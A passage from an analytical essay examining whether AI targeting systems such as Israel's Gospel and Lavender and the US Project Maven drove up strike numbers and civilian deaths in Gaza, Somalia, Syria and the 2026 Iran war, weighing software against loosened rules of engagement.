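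Pressure on commanders, as well as software, led to this wider choice of targets. A former State Department official said that commanders were pushed to find people to raid because the number of raids had become "a metric of success". The military had begun to use the count of raids as it had used the count of trucks in Laos. But Lieutenant General David Rodriguez told Khan (2011), in *Current Pace of Night Raids in Afghanistan "Not Sustainable"*, that the military weighed each raid's benefits against the pain it caused Afghans, and that in many cases the benefits had been worth it.

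As the raids multiplied, they became more accurate and killed fewer civilians. The United Nations counted 98 civilians killed in search operations in 2009, most of them in night raids, and 18 percent fewer in 2010. It warned that it might be missing deaths in places its staff could not reach. ISAF said it got the person it wanted in eight of ten raids. Afghans interviewed by Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office often agreed that soldiers now mostly went to houses where insurgents had been.

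Yet better accuracy could not offset such a large increase in raids. At 1,700 raids in three months, a 20 percent failure rate means 340 raids that did not get the intended person. If raids had risen fivefold, there would have been about 340 in a three-month period before the increase, so the number of failures would not have fallen even if every earlier raid had failed. Some of the later failures were raids on the right house after the man had left, but soldiers still entered a family's home at night.

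Some errors came from trusting a phone number. In 2010, American special forces attacked an election convoy because they were tracking a SIM card they believed belonged to a senior Taliban leader. *The Takhar attack*, Clark's report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, identifies the man they killed as Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001 and was helping a relative run for parliament. Several other people in the convoy also died. The coalition maintained that it had killed the right man.

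Clark interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the unit responsible. Clark told The Intercept that Amanullah was well known in the area, and that the officers would have learned who he was if they had had any understanding of human sources. More records of the same phone would have given the unit a more precise location for the SIM card but would not have corrected the name attached to it.

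## Israel's target production before and during the Gaza war

Israel created a permanent organisation to fix the kind of target shortage that NATO had faced in Kosovo. In earlier campaigns in Gaza, its air force worked through a bank of targets that analysts had researched and vetted one by one. The Guardian reported in December 2023 that the air force had repeatedly run out of targets in those campaigns.

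### The Targets Directorate

Military intelligence set up the Targets Directorate in March 2019, according to the news agency JNS. Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff from 2019 to 2023, described its results soon after he retired, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*. He said its hundreds of officers and soldiers used AI to turn large amounts of data into targets. "In the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year," Kochavi said. By his account, the directorate produced 100 a day during the 11-day operation of May 2021, and the military attacked half of them.

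Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. But at an intelligence conference, Kochavi said the military now produced as many targets in a month or two as it used to identify in a year, which would be a six- to twelvefold increase. The figure of 50 a year also can't cover everything Israel bombed, because at that rate the 5,000 or more targets it struck in Gaza in 2014 would have taken at least a century to prepare. Kochavi was probably comparing carefully researched peacetime targets with the output of a wartime rush. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites press reports that credit the AI system with only about 200 targets in the whole 2021 operation, so people may have found most of the others.

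Kochavi told the conference that "we almost didn't have to build new sensors", because the directorate connected existing ones to AI. If so, the first increase in targets came from data Israel already collected, without a matching rise in collection. Unit 8200's archive of phone calls came later.

Yossi Sariel, the commander behind that archive, explained the aim in a 2021 book published under a pen name. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, quotes his case for a machine that could generate thousands of targets during a war. Sariel wanted it to remove a "human bottleneck" in approving targets as well as finding them.

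### Targets struck in four campaigns

In November 2023, +972 Magazine compared how many targets Israel had struck in successive Gaza campaigns. War on the Rocks' *Will Israel's Algorithmic Counter-Insurgency Proliferate to the West?* (2025) gives the same figure as +972 for the latest campaign.

| Campaign | Days | Targets struck | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | about 190 |
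| July–August 2014 | 51 | about 5,300–6,200 | about 100–120 |
| May 2021 | 11 | about 1,500 | about 140 |
| From 7 October 2023 | first 35 | about 15,000 | about 430 |

The 2014 average is low partly because the 51 days included ceasefires. Target counts are also an uneven measure, since a single target can be a tower block or a rocket launcher in a field.

In 2021 the air force struck fewer targets a day than in 2012, even though Israel had since gained the directorate, its AI and Fire Factory, software for planning air strikes quickly that was first used in combat in the 2021 operation (Sylvia, 2025). Half of the directorate's new targets went unused that year. In August 2022 the air force hit 200 Islamic Jihad targets in 55 hours, or about 87 a day. Kochavi, quoted by All Israel News, credited this largely to the new target organisation. The 2022 campaign was against a smaller enemy, but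 neither operation suggests that better target production was enough to raise the pace of bombing.

After 7 October 2023, the pace roughly tripled. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, published about four weeks into the war, the directorate had begun with several thousand targets in Gaza and was adding about 150 a day. Even if it had started with 5,000, it would have had only about 10,250 by day 35, when the military had struck 15,000. Other units must have supplied many of the rest, unless the military counted repeated strikes on the same place.

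### What Gospel and Lavender do

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, as generating lists of buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender as rating people by their suspected links to armed groups. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a more limited role for Gospel, saying it combines separate sets of data and suggests objects that may have a military use, which an analyst must then examine.

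The inputs came from surveillance that Israel had built up over years. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, lists phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals among the sources that systems such as Gospel could cross-check. There were too many calls to follow by hand. One common method compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system flagged and recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to decide whether they had found a wanted militant.

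According to Abraham, Lavender learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members from data, then looked for them in the rest of the population. It gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Sariel's book gives examples of characteristics such a machine might use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses. These are poor clues in wartime, when families flee their homes and people lose phones or lend them to relatives.

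The choice of training data could also produce errors. One person who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told Abraham that their training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, among them civil defence workers. Lavender would then have been more likely to identify someone as a militant if their phone use resembled a rescue worker's. The system used in 2021 had a different fault. Blaise Misztal, whose research group reviewed that year's operation, told OPB that the military had kept no data on the candidates its analysts had rejected. The software therefore had many examples of targets but none of the candidates that analysts had ruled out.

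Once a name was on the list, other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when that person entered the family house. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike suspects at home, usually at night while their families were present, because suspects were easier to locate there.

### What happens when the cut-off falls

A person is nominated as a target only if their score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose a city has 100,000 men, 5,000 of them militants, and software has scored them all.

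| Cut-off score | Names on the list | Militants | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 300 | 10% |
| 80 | 4,500 | 3,600 | 900 | 20% |
| 70 | 7,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 40% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 80 adds 1,500 names, 600 of them civilians. Lowering it to 70 adds another 2,500, of which 1,900, or about three in four, are civilians. The civilian share rises quickly because the most obvious militants are already on the list and civilians outnumber militants 19 to 1. At a cut-off of 70, the software wrongly lists only 3 percent of the civilians, but that is 2,800 people.

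Abraham's main source, a senior officer identified only as B., said the army lowered the cut-off for attacks on days when too few people scored high enough, while superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed constantly with the army's definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the system also began marking police officers and civil defence workers.

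About two weeks into the war, Abraham writes, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people listed, about 3,700 of them were not militants. But a sample drawn at one cut-off is weak evidence of the error rate in a later list drawn up at a lower one. In the invented city, lowering the cut-off from 90 to 70 raises the error rate from 10 percent to 40 percent.

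*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the process into stages at which a military can prevent such mistakes. Before any software runs, someone decides which class of people the force may lawfully attack and which characteristics will identify them. An officer who checks a name at the end can't easily correct a bad choice at either stage.

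### Twenty seconds for each name

B. told Abraham that the check on a junior suspect took about 20 seconds and only confirmed that the target was a man. The armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman's name meant the machine had probably made a mistake. The check would therefore catch the error if a militant's wife had his phone, but not if his son or brother had it. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose from militants giving their phones to other men, who were often bombed at home with their families.

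At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At half an hour each, the same list would take one person 18,500 hours, or roughly ten years. Another officer defended the short checks, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time and that in war one accepts the machine's margin of error and the risk of killing civilians by mistake. As with Dupuit's paving stones, targets of such low value were worth pursuing only if review, like analysis, took little time, so the army shortened the review.

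The military rejects this account. In its April 2024 reply to The Guardian, the IDF said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a "list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. In its public explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF still says that an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on the strike. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

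The military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after hearing the person talk about belonging to Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that this had never been policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

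Abraham's account relies on six anonymous intelligence officers. The 20-second figure comes only from B., who is also the main source for the falling cut-off. Fortune (2024) reported the story but said it could not verify the officers' statements. Abraham says in +972 Magazine's late-2025 podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that a major claim based only on testimony normally needs at least three sources. Kingsley's reporting supports the claim that some units relied on Lavender's list, but it does not corroborate the figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds or 10 percent.

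### The order of 7 October

The evidence that Israel changed its rules is much firmer. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. At 1 p.m. that day, Kingsley reports, the military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each attack. Kingsley and other reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymously, but they also reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew about them. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed and said its methods had remained lawful in an unprecedented war.

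In earlier wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk up to five civilian deaths, but rarely ten or more. Abraham's sources gave a similar figure for the new limit, 15 to 20 civilians for a junior militant, and said the army had allowed none for such targets before the war. Both investigations found that commanders sometimes approved strikes on senior Hamas leaders even when they expected to endanger more than 100 civilians.

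On 8 October the high command also set a limit for Gaza as a whole, allowing strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day. Officials called it a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar consulted by the newspaper, warned that officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the limit two days later. Five officers said superiors encouraged many intelligence staff to propose a set number of targets each day, much like the target goal in Kosovo but with software to help meet it.

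The civilian limit depended on an accurate estimate of how many people were in a building. In the most careful checks, officers listened through a suspect's hacked phone and traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. For most junior suspects they used a rough model instead. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, measured how far phone use in each had fallen since before the war, and assumed that every building in a sector had emptied at the same rate. If 60 people used to live in a building and phone use in its sector is down by 80 percent, the model gives an estimate of 12 people inside, which is within the limit of 20. If displaced relatives have moved in and the building now holds 50, officers would still approve the strike, even though the true number exceeds the limit.

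American special operations officers began warning their Israeli counterparts about this model in November 2023. Delays between checking a target's location and striking made the problem worse. In one strike in mid-November, officers had last checked the target's location seven hours earlier. The target, a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, had already left, and the bomb killed two women.

### Would there have been less destruction without the software?

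Abraham said on the podcast that, for the bombing of suspects' homes, there was "no way to mark so many people for assassination" without AI, because at the start the army did not know who the junior members were. In previous wars an officer had to establish by hand that a person was a senior militant, find the home and learn when the person was there, which was feasible for a few dozen commanders. Whether it would have been feasible for 37,000 people depends on how long each case took, which nobody has published. Five hundred officers working ten hours a day could have covered the list in a month at four hours a name. At 20 hours a name they would have needed five months, and most of the heaviest bombing was over within two.

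There is also a good case that the rules did more than the software to increase the bombing. Israel had AI in 2021 but bombed at about the same pace as before. The order widening the list of targets came about two weeks before the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's names automatically, and the pace did not rise afterward. Israel struck roughly 460 targets a day in the first 26 days and 330 a day in the next nine. Kingsley reports that the military fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months combined. The daily average therefore fell by at least four-fifths while the software remained available. By the later period, the military had begun saving ammunition, had halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, and had already destroyed many of its targets.

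Israel had killed large numbers of civilians before it had these tools. War on the Rocks cites figures of about 1,400 Palestinians killed in the 2008–09 war, including some 773 civilians, and about 2,251 killed in 2014, including 1,462 civilians. An air force can also cause more destruction by using larger bombs, without identifying more people to target. In the first two weeks of the 2023 war, 90 percent of the munitions Israel dropped were 1,000- or 2,000-pound bombs, and two senior officers said the air force had levelled whole office towers when a smaller weapon could have killed the target.

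Faster target production and looser rules may both explain the civilian death toll, because their effects multiply. In a hypothetical campaign of 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, 200 civilians die. If software triples the number of strikes, 600 die. If looser rules instead raise the average to eight deaths a strike, 800 die. With both changes, 2,400 die, and the increase of 2,200 is more than twice the 1,000 deaths that the two changes would add separately. War on the Rocks similarly argues that permissive rules drive much of the harm, while AI allows more strikes under those rules. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than to refine it, and attributes the resulting errors to human choices. The Israeli military, however, said in a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald that its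 tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage".

The test on target value gives the clearest result of the four. One of Abraham's sources said the army preferred unguided bombs for junior suspects because it did not want to waste expensive ones on unimportant people. The IDF replied that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that unguided bombs are standard in modern armies. The drop in target value doesn't prove that automating analysis caused the expansion, since the order of 7 October had explicitly added low-ranking fighters to the list. The staffing test shows no sign that Israel used the software to save labour. Hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for targets alongside the software during the war.

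Rival causes are the hardest to exclude because Israel never fought in Gaza with looser rules and no AI, which would be the most useful comparison. It fought with tighter rules and no AI in 2012 and 2014, with tighter rules and AI in 2021, and with looser rules and AI from October 2023. This record gives some reason to think that AI alone would not have tripled the bombing, but it can't show how much the looser rules alone would have increased it. AI probably mattered most to the policy of bombing individual junior fighters at home, which required tens of thousands of names and addresses, whereas flattening a district did not.

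Later evidence has not closed this gap. In May 2025, during a new offensive, the military told Ynetnews' *IDF* that it had rejected hundreds of Gaza targets to protect civilians and hostages. That could reflect strict or lax review, depending on how many targets it had considered. The 2025 podcast also cites an internal Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians, though such a calculation would count as civilians any fighters whom intelligence had never identified. By 2026 the military was using shared digital systems in its campaigns in Iran and Lebanon. Colonel Rotem Bashi told Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that everyone from headquarters to the pilot now worked from the same data.

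Israeli military units checked the names Lavender produced with very different degrees of care during the same weeks and under the same order. The military could use its own files to compare how many targets each unit nominated and how many of the dead were the people the unit had meant to kill. This would come closer to isolating the effect of the software and the short checks than any comparison between wars.

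## Project Maven from Somalia to the Iran war

Israel first fought a war with AI-assisted targeting in 2021. By then the United States had been using its own system, Project Maven, in Somalia, Iraq and Syria for more than three years. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, founded the project in April 2017 with a Department of Defense memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" with AI and needed to "move much faster".

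Maven's first task was the backlog of drone video, which the Pentagon did not expect to clear by hiring. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017), which covers a speech by the project's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, describes adding 1,000 analysts as "neither realistic nor feasible". Shanahan's stated objective, which Air University quotes, was to turn the Pentagon's "enormous volume of data" into intelligence that people could act on. The project was therefore meant to increase the volume of analysis by getting more usable intelligence from each analyst, though this would not necessarily lead to more strikes.

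### From a drone's camera to a strike

The name Maven now covers both the algorithms that detect objects in images and the Maven Smart System, a platform staff use to view data and plan strikes. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Palantir as the platform's main software integrator.

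If a drone films a missile launcher parked beside a warehouse, a detection model trained on many labelled pictures marks the launcher on the video and classifies it. The first models covered 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense. The Smart System then combines the detection with other data about the same place, such as radar, satellite images and written reports. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system now takes in more than 179 data feeds. If the launcher has appeared in earlier footage, the records may show where its crew usually hides it.

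The software can also rank the launcher against other candidates. During planning for the Iran war, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Staff must then match the launcher with a weapon that is within range and powerful enough to destroy it, preferably without destroying the warehouse. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that staff without Maven do this matching by hand, along with processing the data and asking for permission.

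A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, still has to approve the target. After the strike, the AI tools help assess the damage, and a launcher that seems to have survived can go back on the target list. The system therefore speeds up most of the targeting cycle, but people still determine how long approval takes.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

By December 2017, American forces had been raiding and bombing al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group in Somalia, for more than a decade. That month, Maven reached Baledogle, an air base where special forces were stationed, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which cites Manson's book. Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, and used its data to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project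 Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes a version of the article published by The Intercept. The last row follows from those three.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

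Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The per-strike comparison is fragile because it depends on perhaps nine strikes that harmed civilians in the first period and just over 30 in the second, so one unusually deadly night could change the average.

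Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with reasonably good evidence. The two periods in the comparison add up to at least 104 deaths, more than the low end of that range for the whole war, so Shabibi probably included weaker reports. American forces have confirmed only five civilian deaths.

The strikes could easily have multiplied without Maven. In March 2017, nine months before it arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. In the bottleneck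 formula, the new rules enlarged the supply of permissible targets and shortened the review, and both changes would raise the number of strikes even if analysis got no faster.

The new rules were also in force for about nine months of Shabibi's "before" period, so the comparison is a little less biased against Maven than if both changes had come in the same month. It still can't separate their effects. Shabibi acknowledges these other causes and notes that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

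The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia during President Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone, and 51 during President Biden's four years, according to figures from the journalist Dave DeCamp in Common Dreams. Biden's total averages about 13 a year, four-fifths below the 2019 count, even though Maven continued. Trump then loosened the rules again and the count reached 124 in 2025, as DeCamp reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). There had been at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

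If Maven had been the main cause, strikes should have stayed high under Biden, but their number rose and fell with the rules. The software may still have contributed, since the 2025 total was nearly double that of 2019 and the rules were loose in both years. But the United States was also bombing a branch of the Islamic State in Somalia and supporting government troops in heavy ground fighting, and either could account for the difference.

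### The vehicle near Barisha

There is better evidence that Maven led to an additional strike on one night in Syria. On 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. They aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home after a day at an olive press.

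Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching the area had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) also recounts it. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review.

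The software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it supplied part of a prediction, and people still had to establish who was in the vehicle and whether it threatened the raid. Without the software, the commander would probably not have known about the vehicle and the three men would have driven home. A commander would still want this kind of detection because in another raid it could reveal a lorry full of armed men and save the soldiers' lives.

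Early Maven models often failed even at detection. According to Manson, the first generation was less than 30 percent accurate in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10 percent. Such a model would have saved analysts little time, whether accuracy meant the share of objects found or the share of alerts that were correct. If the models found 30 of every 100 vehicles in the footage, someone still had to watch all of it to find the other 70. If 30 of every 100 alerts were correct, someone had to dismiss the 70 false ones.

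The figures may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's models first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. But if the models performed as badly there as elsewhere, staff probably did not rely on them until well after December 2017. In that case, the timing test counts against Maven as a cause of the rise from 64 strikes to 153.

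### Twenty soldiers and 5,000 targets a day

Later versions worked far better. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes the exercises and compares the corps with the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many considered the most efficient in American military history. According to Army Times, that cell had more than 2,000 staff, and the corps matched its work with 20 soldiers.

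Taken literally, the comparison means each soldier did the work of 100. But the corps was demonstrating a system in exercises, while the 2003 cell covered a real war over a wide area, with an enemy that moved and hid. Networks, sensors and ordinary computers had also improved since 2003, so Maven doesn't account for the whole gain. The comparison is good evidence that targeting staff could be far smaller, but not a reliable measure of how much smaller.

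The corps' ultimate goal, according to the CSET study, was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 soldiers shared the work, they could spend 72 seconds on each decision. A commander who considered every one personally would have 3.6 seconds. Many of these decisions would not concern a strike, but the goal leaves little doubt that the corps meant to use the saved labour to make more decisions rather than to shrink its staff.

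The Pentagon as a whole spread the software in the same way. CSIS reports that the Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and would have about 80,000 a year later if it kept growing at the rate Palantir claimed. Under the staffing test, this growth is consistent with an expanding activity, although many of those users may be planning supplies or reading maps rather than choosing targets.

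Manson told GZERO Media that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models, and 5,000 with models such as Anthropic's Claude. Processing a target can mean anything from opening a record to preparing a complete file for a commander, so these figures are hard to compare with the output of a human staff. They also measure capacity, and a force may approve and strike far fewer targets than it can process. Manson described an army targeter who was sceptical at first but came to click "accept" on one suggestion after another, though accepting a suggestion was not the same as carrying out a strike.

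### The bombing of Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 after a month. The Washington Post reported a total for 11 March from US Central Command, which ran the American campaign. The daily averages in the table assume that all three totals count American strikes.

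| Date | Targets struck so far | Average a day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | more than 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 11 March | 5,500 | about 450 |
| late March | 13,000 | about 440 |

After the first day, the pace settled at somewhat more than 400 targets a day. Maven's reported capacity was more than ten times that. Even the older version, at 1,000 targets a day, could have processed 13,000 in under two weeks. The increase in capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day therefore can't by itself explain how many targets American forces struck, unless staff had to process many candidates for each one they approved. Something else limited the pace, such as aircraft, munitions, review or the number of places worth hitting.

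The first day is an even poorer measure of how fast the analysis was, because the target lists already existed. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" choosing sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the United States had spent decades preparing plans and targets for a war with Iran. Staff added hundreds more locations in the final weeks before the attack. Neither government has published how many of the first 1,000 targets came from these lists, but a planned campaign would normally start with them.

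Maven helped with that preparation. Two people familiar with its use told the newspaper that Maven and Claude had turned weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools could cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions. The Pentagon was using Claude in the campaign while trying to replace it after a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

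According to an Airwars analysis in Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'*, the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours of the Iran war than the coalition against the Islamic State did in its first six months. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the earlier campaign began with few prepared targets, against a militia hiding among civilians. Iran had air bases, missile factories and a navy, and the United States had moved hundreds of aircraft into the region before the first strike.

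The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) puts the cost of the American operation at $33.4 billion up to 29 June, including $22.3 billion for munitions. Dividing the munitions bill by 13,000 targets gives about $1.7 million each. This overstates the cost of a typical strike, because the bill runs to the end of June and probably includes interceptors that American forces fired at Iranian missiles. Even at a tenth of that price, analysts' time would be a small part of the cost of a strike, so cheaper analysis could have increased the bombing of Iran only by removing a bottleneck.

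By July, targets were scarce. Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Even if Maven could still process thousands of targets a day, it was not finding thousands more that commanders considered worth a missile. This fits Bessen's account of satisfied demand, although political leaders could have added another class of target.

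By the other tests, Maven played a supporting role at most. The president's order set the date of the bombing, and American commands had been using the software well before then. Central Command was bringing in extra analysts to vet targets as conditions changed, so it did not save labour. Nobody outside the military can say whether the ten-thousandth target was worth less than the hundredth, because the Pentagon hasn't published how it ranked them.

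Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The truck counts over Laos were a weak measure of success for the same reason. Iran was still striking American forces and tankers in late November 2026, almost nine months after the first strikes.

### The school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Parents had begun to arrive because the school had called them to collect their children.

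The number of dead is still disputed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, a total of 182, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Iranian authorities told The New York Times (2026) that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. A UN fact-finding mission later found that at least 156 had died, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). O'Connor gives the same total and says 120 of the dead were children.

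The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 a wall went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and the school got its own entrances. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when Central Command received the data and its officers used it to produce coordinates. One person told The Washington Post that the entry described a factory. The missile apparently hit the building it was aimed at, and the error was in the target data, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

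An office should have been keeping that record up to date, as each target in the agency's database has a number and an office responsible for it. But a person familiar with the process said the volume of data and targets could have overwhelmed the staff. Three others said that older targets may not have been vetted again, given the speed and scale of the operation. If an analyst needs two hours a year to recheck each record, a bank of 10,000 targets needs about 11 full-time analysts just for upkeep, for as long as the bank exists. Employing them would cost little compared with $22.3 billion of munitions, but headquarters can easily postpone their work when it wants more targets.

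The Pentagon began a formal investigation in March and has not released its findings. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In September, experts working for the UN's main human rights body found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in another strike, which hit a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, where 22 people died (Associated Press, 2026, *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes*).

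Nobody has shown publicly that Maven suggested the school. It was ranking targets for the campaign, so it may well have processed the entry, and O'Connor cites media reports that blame over-reliance on AI as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. A former senior defence official cautioned The Washington Post against that conclusion, saying it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. If it was already listed, people made the original error years before the war, and Maven would have sped that error through a process in which slower staff might have looked at the building again. They might also have missed it, as staff did in 1999 when they bombed the embassy despite working slowly.

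### Could the software spare civilians?

Supporters of these systems can cite the same case, because automating analysis could lead to more checking as well as more targets. By 2017 the school's play area was visible on Google Earth, and later pictures show a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. A program that compared every entry in the database with recent satellite images could have flagged the building for a person to examine. Software can recheck thousands of sites in the week before a war, which no staff of analysts will ever do, and it can apply the same scrutiny to each one. People also make errors when they are overwhelmed, as investigators concluded the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* did in 1988 when it shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

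Palantir makes a broader version of this claim. Its spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was "critical" to deterring wars and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The company's published reply included no figures on civilian harm.

The benefit may not appear, according to Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and software that copies existing procedures can make such errors happen faster. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". Militaries could therefore address part of the problem by changing what they buy, without waiting for better AI.

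As with the night raids in Afghanistan, greater accuracy would also have to more than offset the increase in strikes to reduce total deaths. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent just to keep the total at 25, but they rose by about a third. This doesn't prove that Maven made strikes less accurate, because the looser rules alone could have raised the toll, and it might have risen further without the software. Shabibi draws the narrower and sounder conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm.

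Better evidence would require the military to record which strikes used AI and what each one hit. Airwars has suggested that the United States may not record which strikes used AI. In 2025, US Africa Command carried out a record number of strikes in Somalia and stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm from its strikes there.

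## How much review people can supply

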